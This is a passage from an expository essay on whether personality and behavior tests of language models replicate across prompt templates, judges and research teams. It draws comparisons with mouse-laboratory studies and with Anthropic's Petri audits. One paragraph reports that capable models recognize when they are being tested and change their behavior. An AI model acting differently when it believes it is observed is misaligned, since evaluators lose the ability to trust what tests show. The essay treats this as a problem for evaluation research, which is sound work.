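The activation scores hardly change, but which model scores as more open depends on the method. Qwen leads by 10 points on the short questionnaire, and Llama leads by more than 10 on the activation measure. Llama also scores higher on the open-ended questions, but that is not independent support, because the same judge model supplied scores for both methods.

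Stability across prompts cannot show which method is right, because a program that gave every model a score of 50 would be perfectly stable. Lin compares the problem to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water, where it shows the same maximum reading every time and gives little information about the temperature. The paper on the activation method claims to reduce variation, not to give correctly calibrated scores, and acknowledges that a stable score may capture a trait incompletely if the prompts cover too narrow a range. The method also assumes that neutral behavior lies on a straight line between the two extremes.

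Better evidence would be a score that predicts what the model does in other situations. Lin reviews several studies that checked for this, and their results are mixed. One model scored low on extraversion in a questionnaire but gave highly extraverted replies to open-ended scenarios. In simulated versions of Milgram's obedience experiments, models told to be highly agreeable disobeyed earlier than models with no such instruction. However, a test based on word associations correlated above .85 with the sentiment of text that the models wrote. The paper on activations reports no test of whether its scores predict behavior in other situations. Its method requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers cannot use it on most commercial models.

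### Where the analogy may fail

Any team can copy a prompt template exactly, unlike the conditions in a mouse laboratory. If every team used the same template on the same downloaded model, their results would agree almost perfectly. A mouse result that depends on local conditions will probably fail to replicate somewhere, which warns researchers of the problem. Teams that all used one popular template would lose this warning, and could replicate a personality difference for years even though it exists only in that template.

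Language model tests are easy to harmonize because teams can copy them, and easy to heterogenize because runs take few resources. A team that adds nine templates only has to write nine short texts, whereas a laboratory that adds conditions has to house, feed and schedule its mice to fit them. Researchers also already know that templates change answers a great deal, so varying the template is more promising than varying the experimenter, which did not help in the 2022 mouse trial.

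Varying the template may not make research teams agree. If teams disagree mainly because they score invalid answers differently or test different versions of a model, using ten templates will do little. A trial could settle this, as Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues did for mice. Several teams would test the same models three times: with their usual methods, with one shared protocol, and with their usual methods plus a varied set of templates. The important result would be how much the differences between models vary from team to team.

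A more basic difficulty is that nobody has defined the population of prompts. A researcher could in principle list all mouse laboratories and draw a random sample, but the possible prompt templates are endless, and most teams write their own or ask a language model to paraphrase one. The same problem affects scenarios. Anthropic notes that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many of the starting instructions could plausibly bring out a behavior, and calls that number "largely arbitrary". Comparisons between models are safer, but could also change with the mix of scenarios.

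A narrow sample of templates also makes the estimated standard error too small. Suppose that in the example above, 0.05 of the interaction variance of 0.09 comes from the five-point answer format and the rest from the wording. Averaging over ten templates with the same format reduces only the variance from wording. The true standard error is then 0.34, not 0.15, and the scatter among the ten differences would not reveal the error. A team should therefore vary the parts that previous studies found most important, such as the instruction and the order of the options, before collecting more paraphrases. It should also state which kinds of prompt its result covers.

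Even varied questionnaires may all be recognizable as tests, and many capable models notice when they are being tested and change their behavior. When Anthropic made the test scenarios in Petri more realistic, signs that Claude models recognized the test fell by a median of 47%.

A changed answer may reflect a real difference in behavior rather than an error. A model may really be more cautious when it gives medical advice than when it helps with a story, just as Rampon's mice really did remember less in standard cages. An average over the two contexts would then not describe the model's behavior in either. Lin points out that identical prompts keep a comparison controlled, but adapting the prompt to each context may represent the trait better.

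The two cases call for different treatment, and a crossed design can help to separate them. The researcher would put each context, such as medical advice or fiction, into several equivalent templates. If the scores differ between contexts in the same way across templates, the context probably matters. If the scores change just as much when only the answer labels change, the differences reflect the test more than the context. The researcher would then need to observe the model giving medical advice and writing stories, because it could describe itself as cautious in one context and bold in the other but behave the same way in both.
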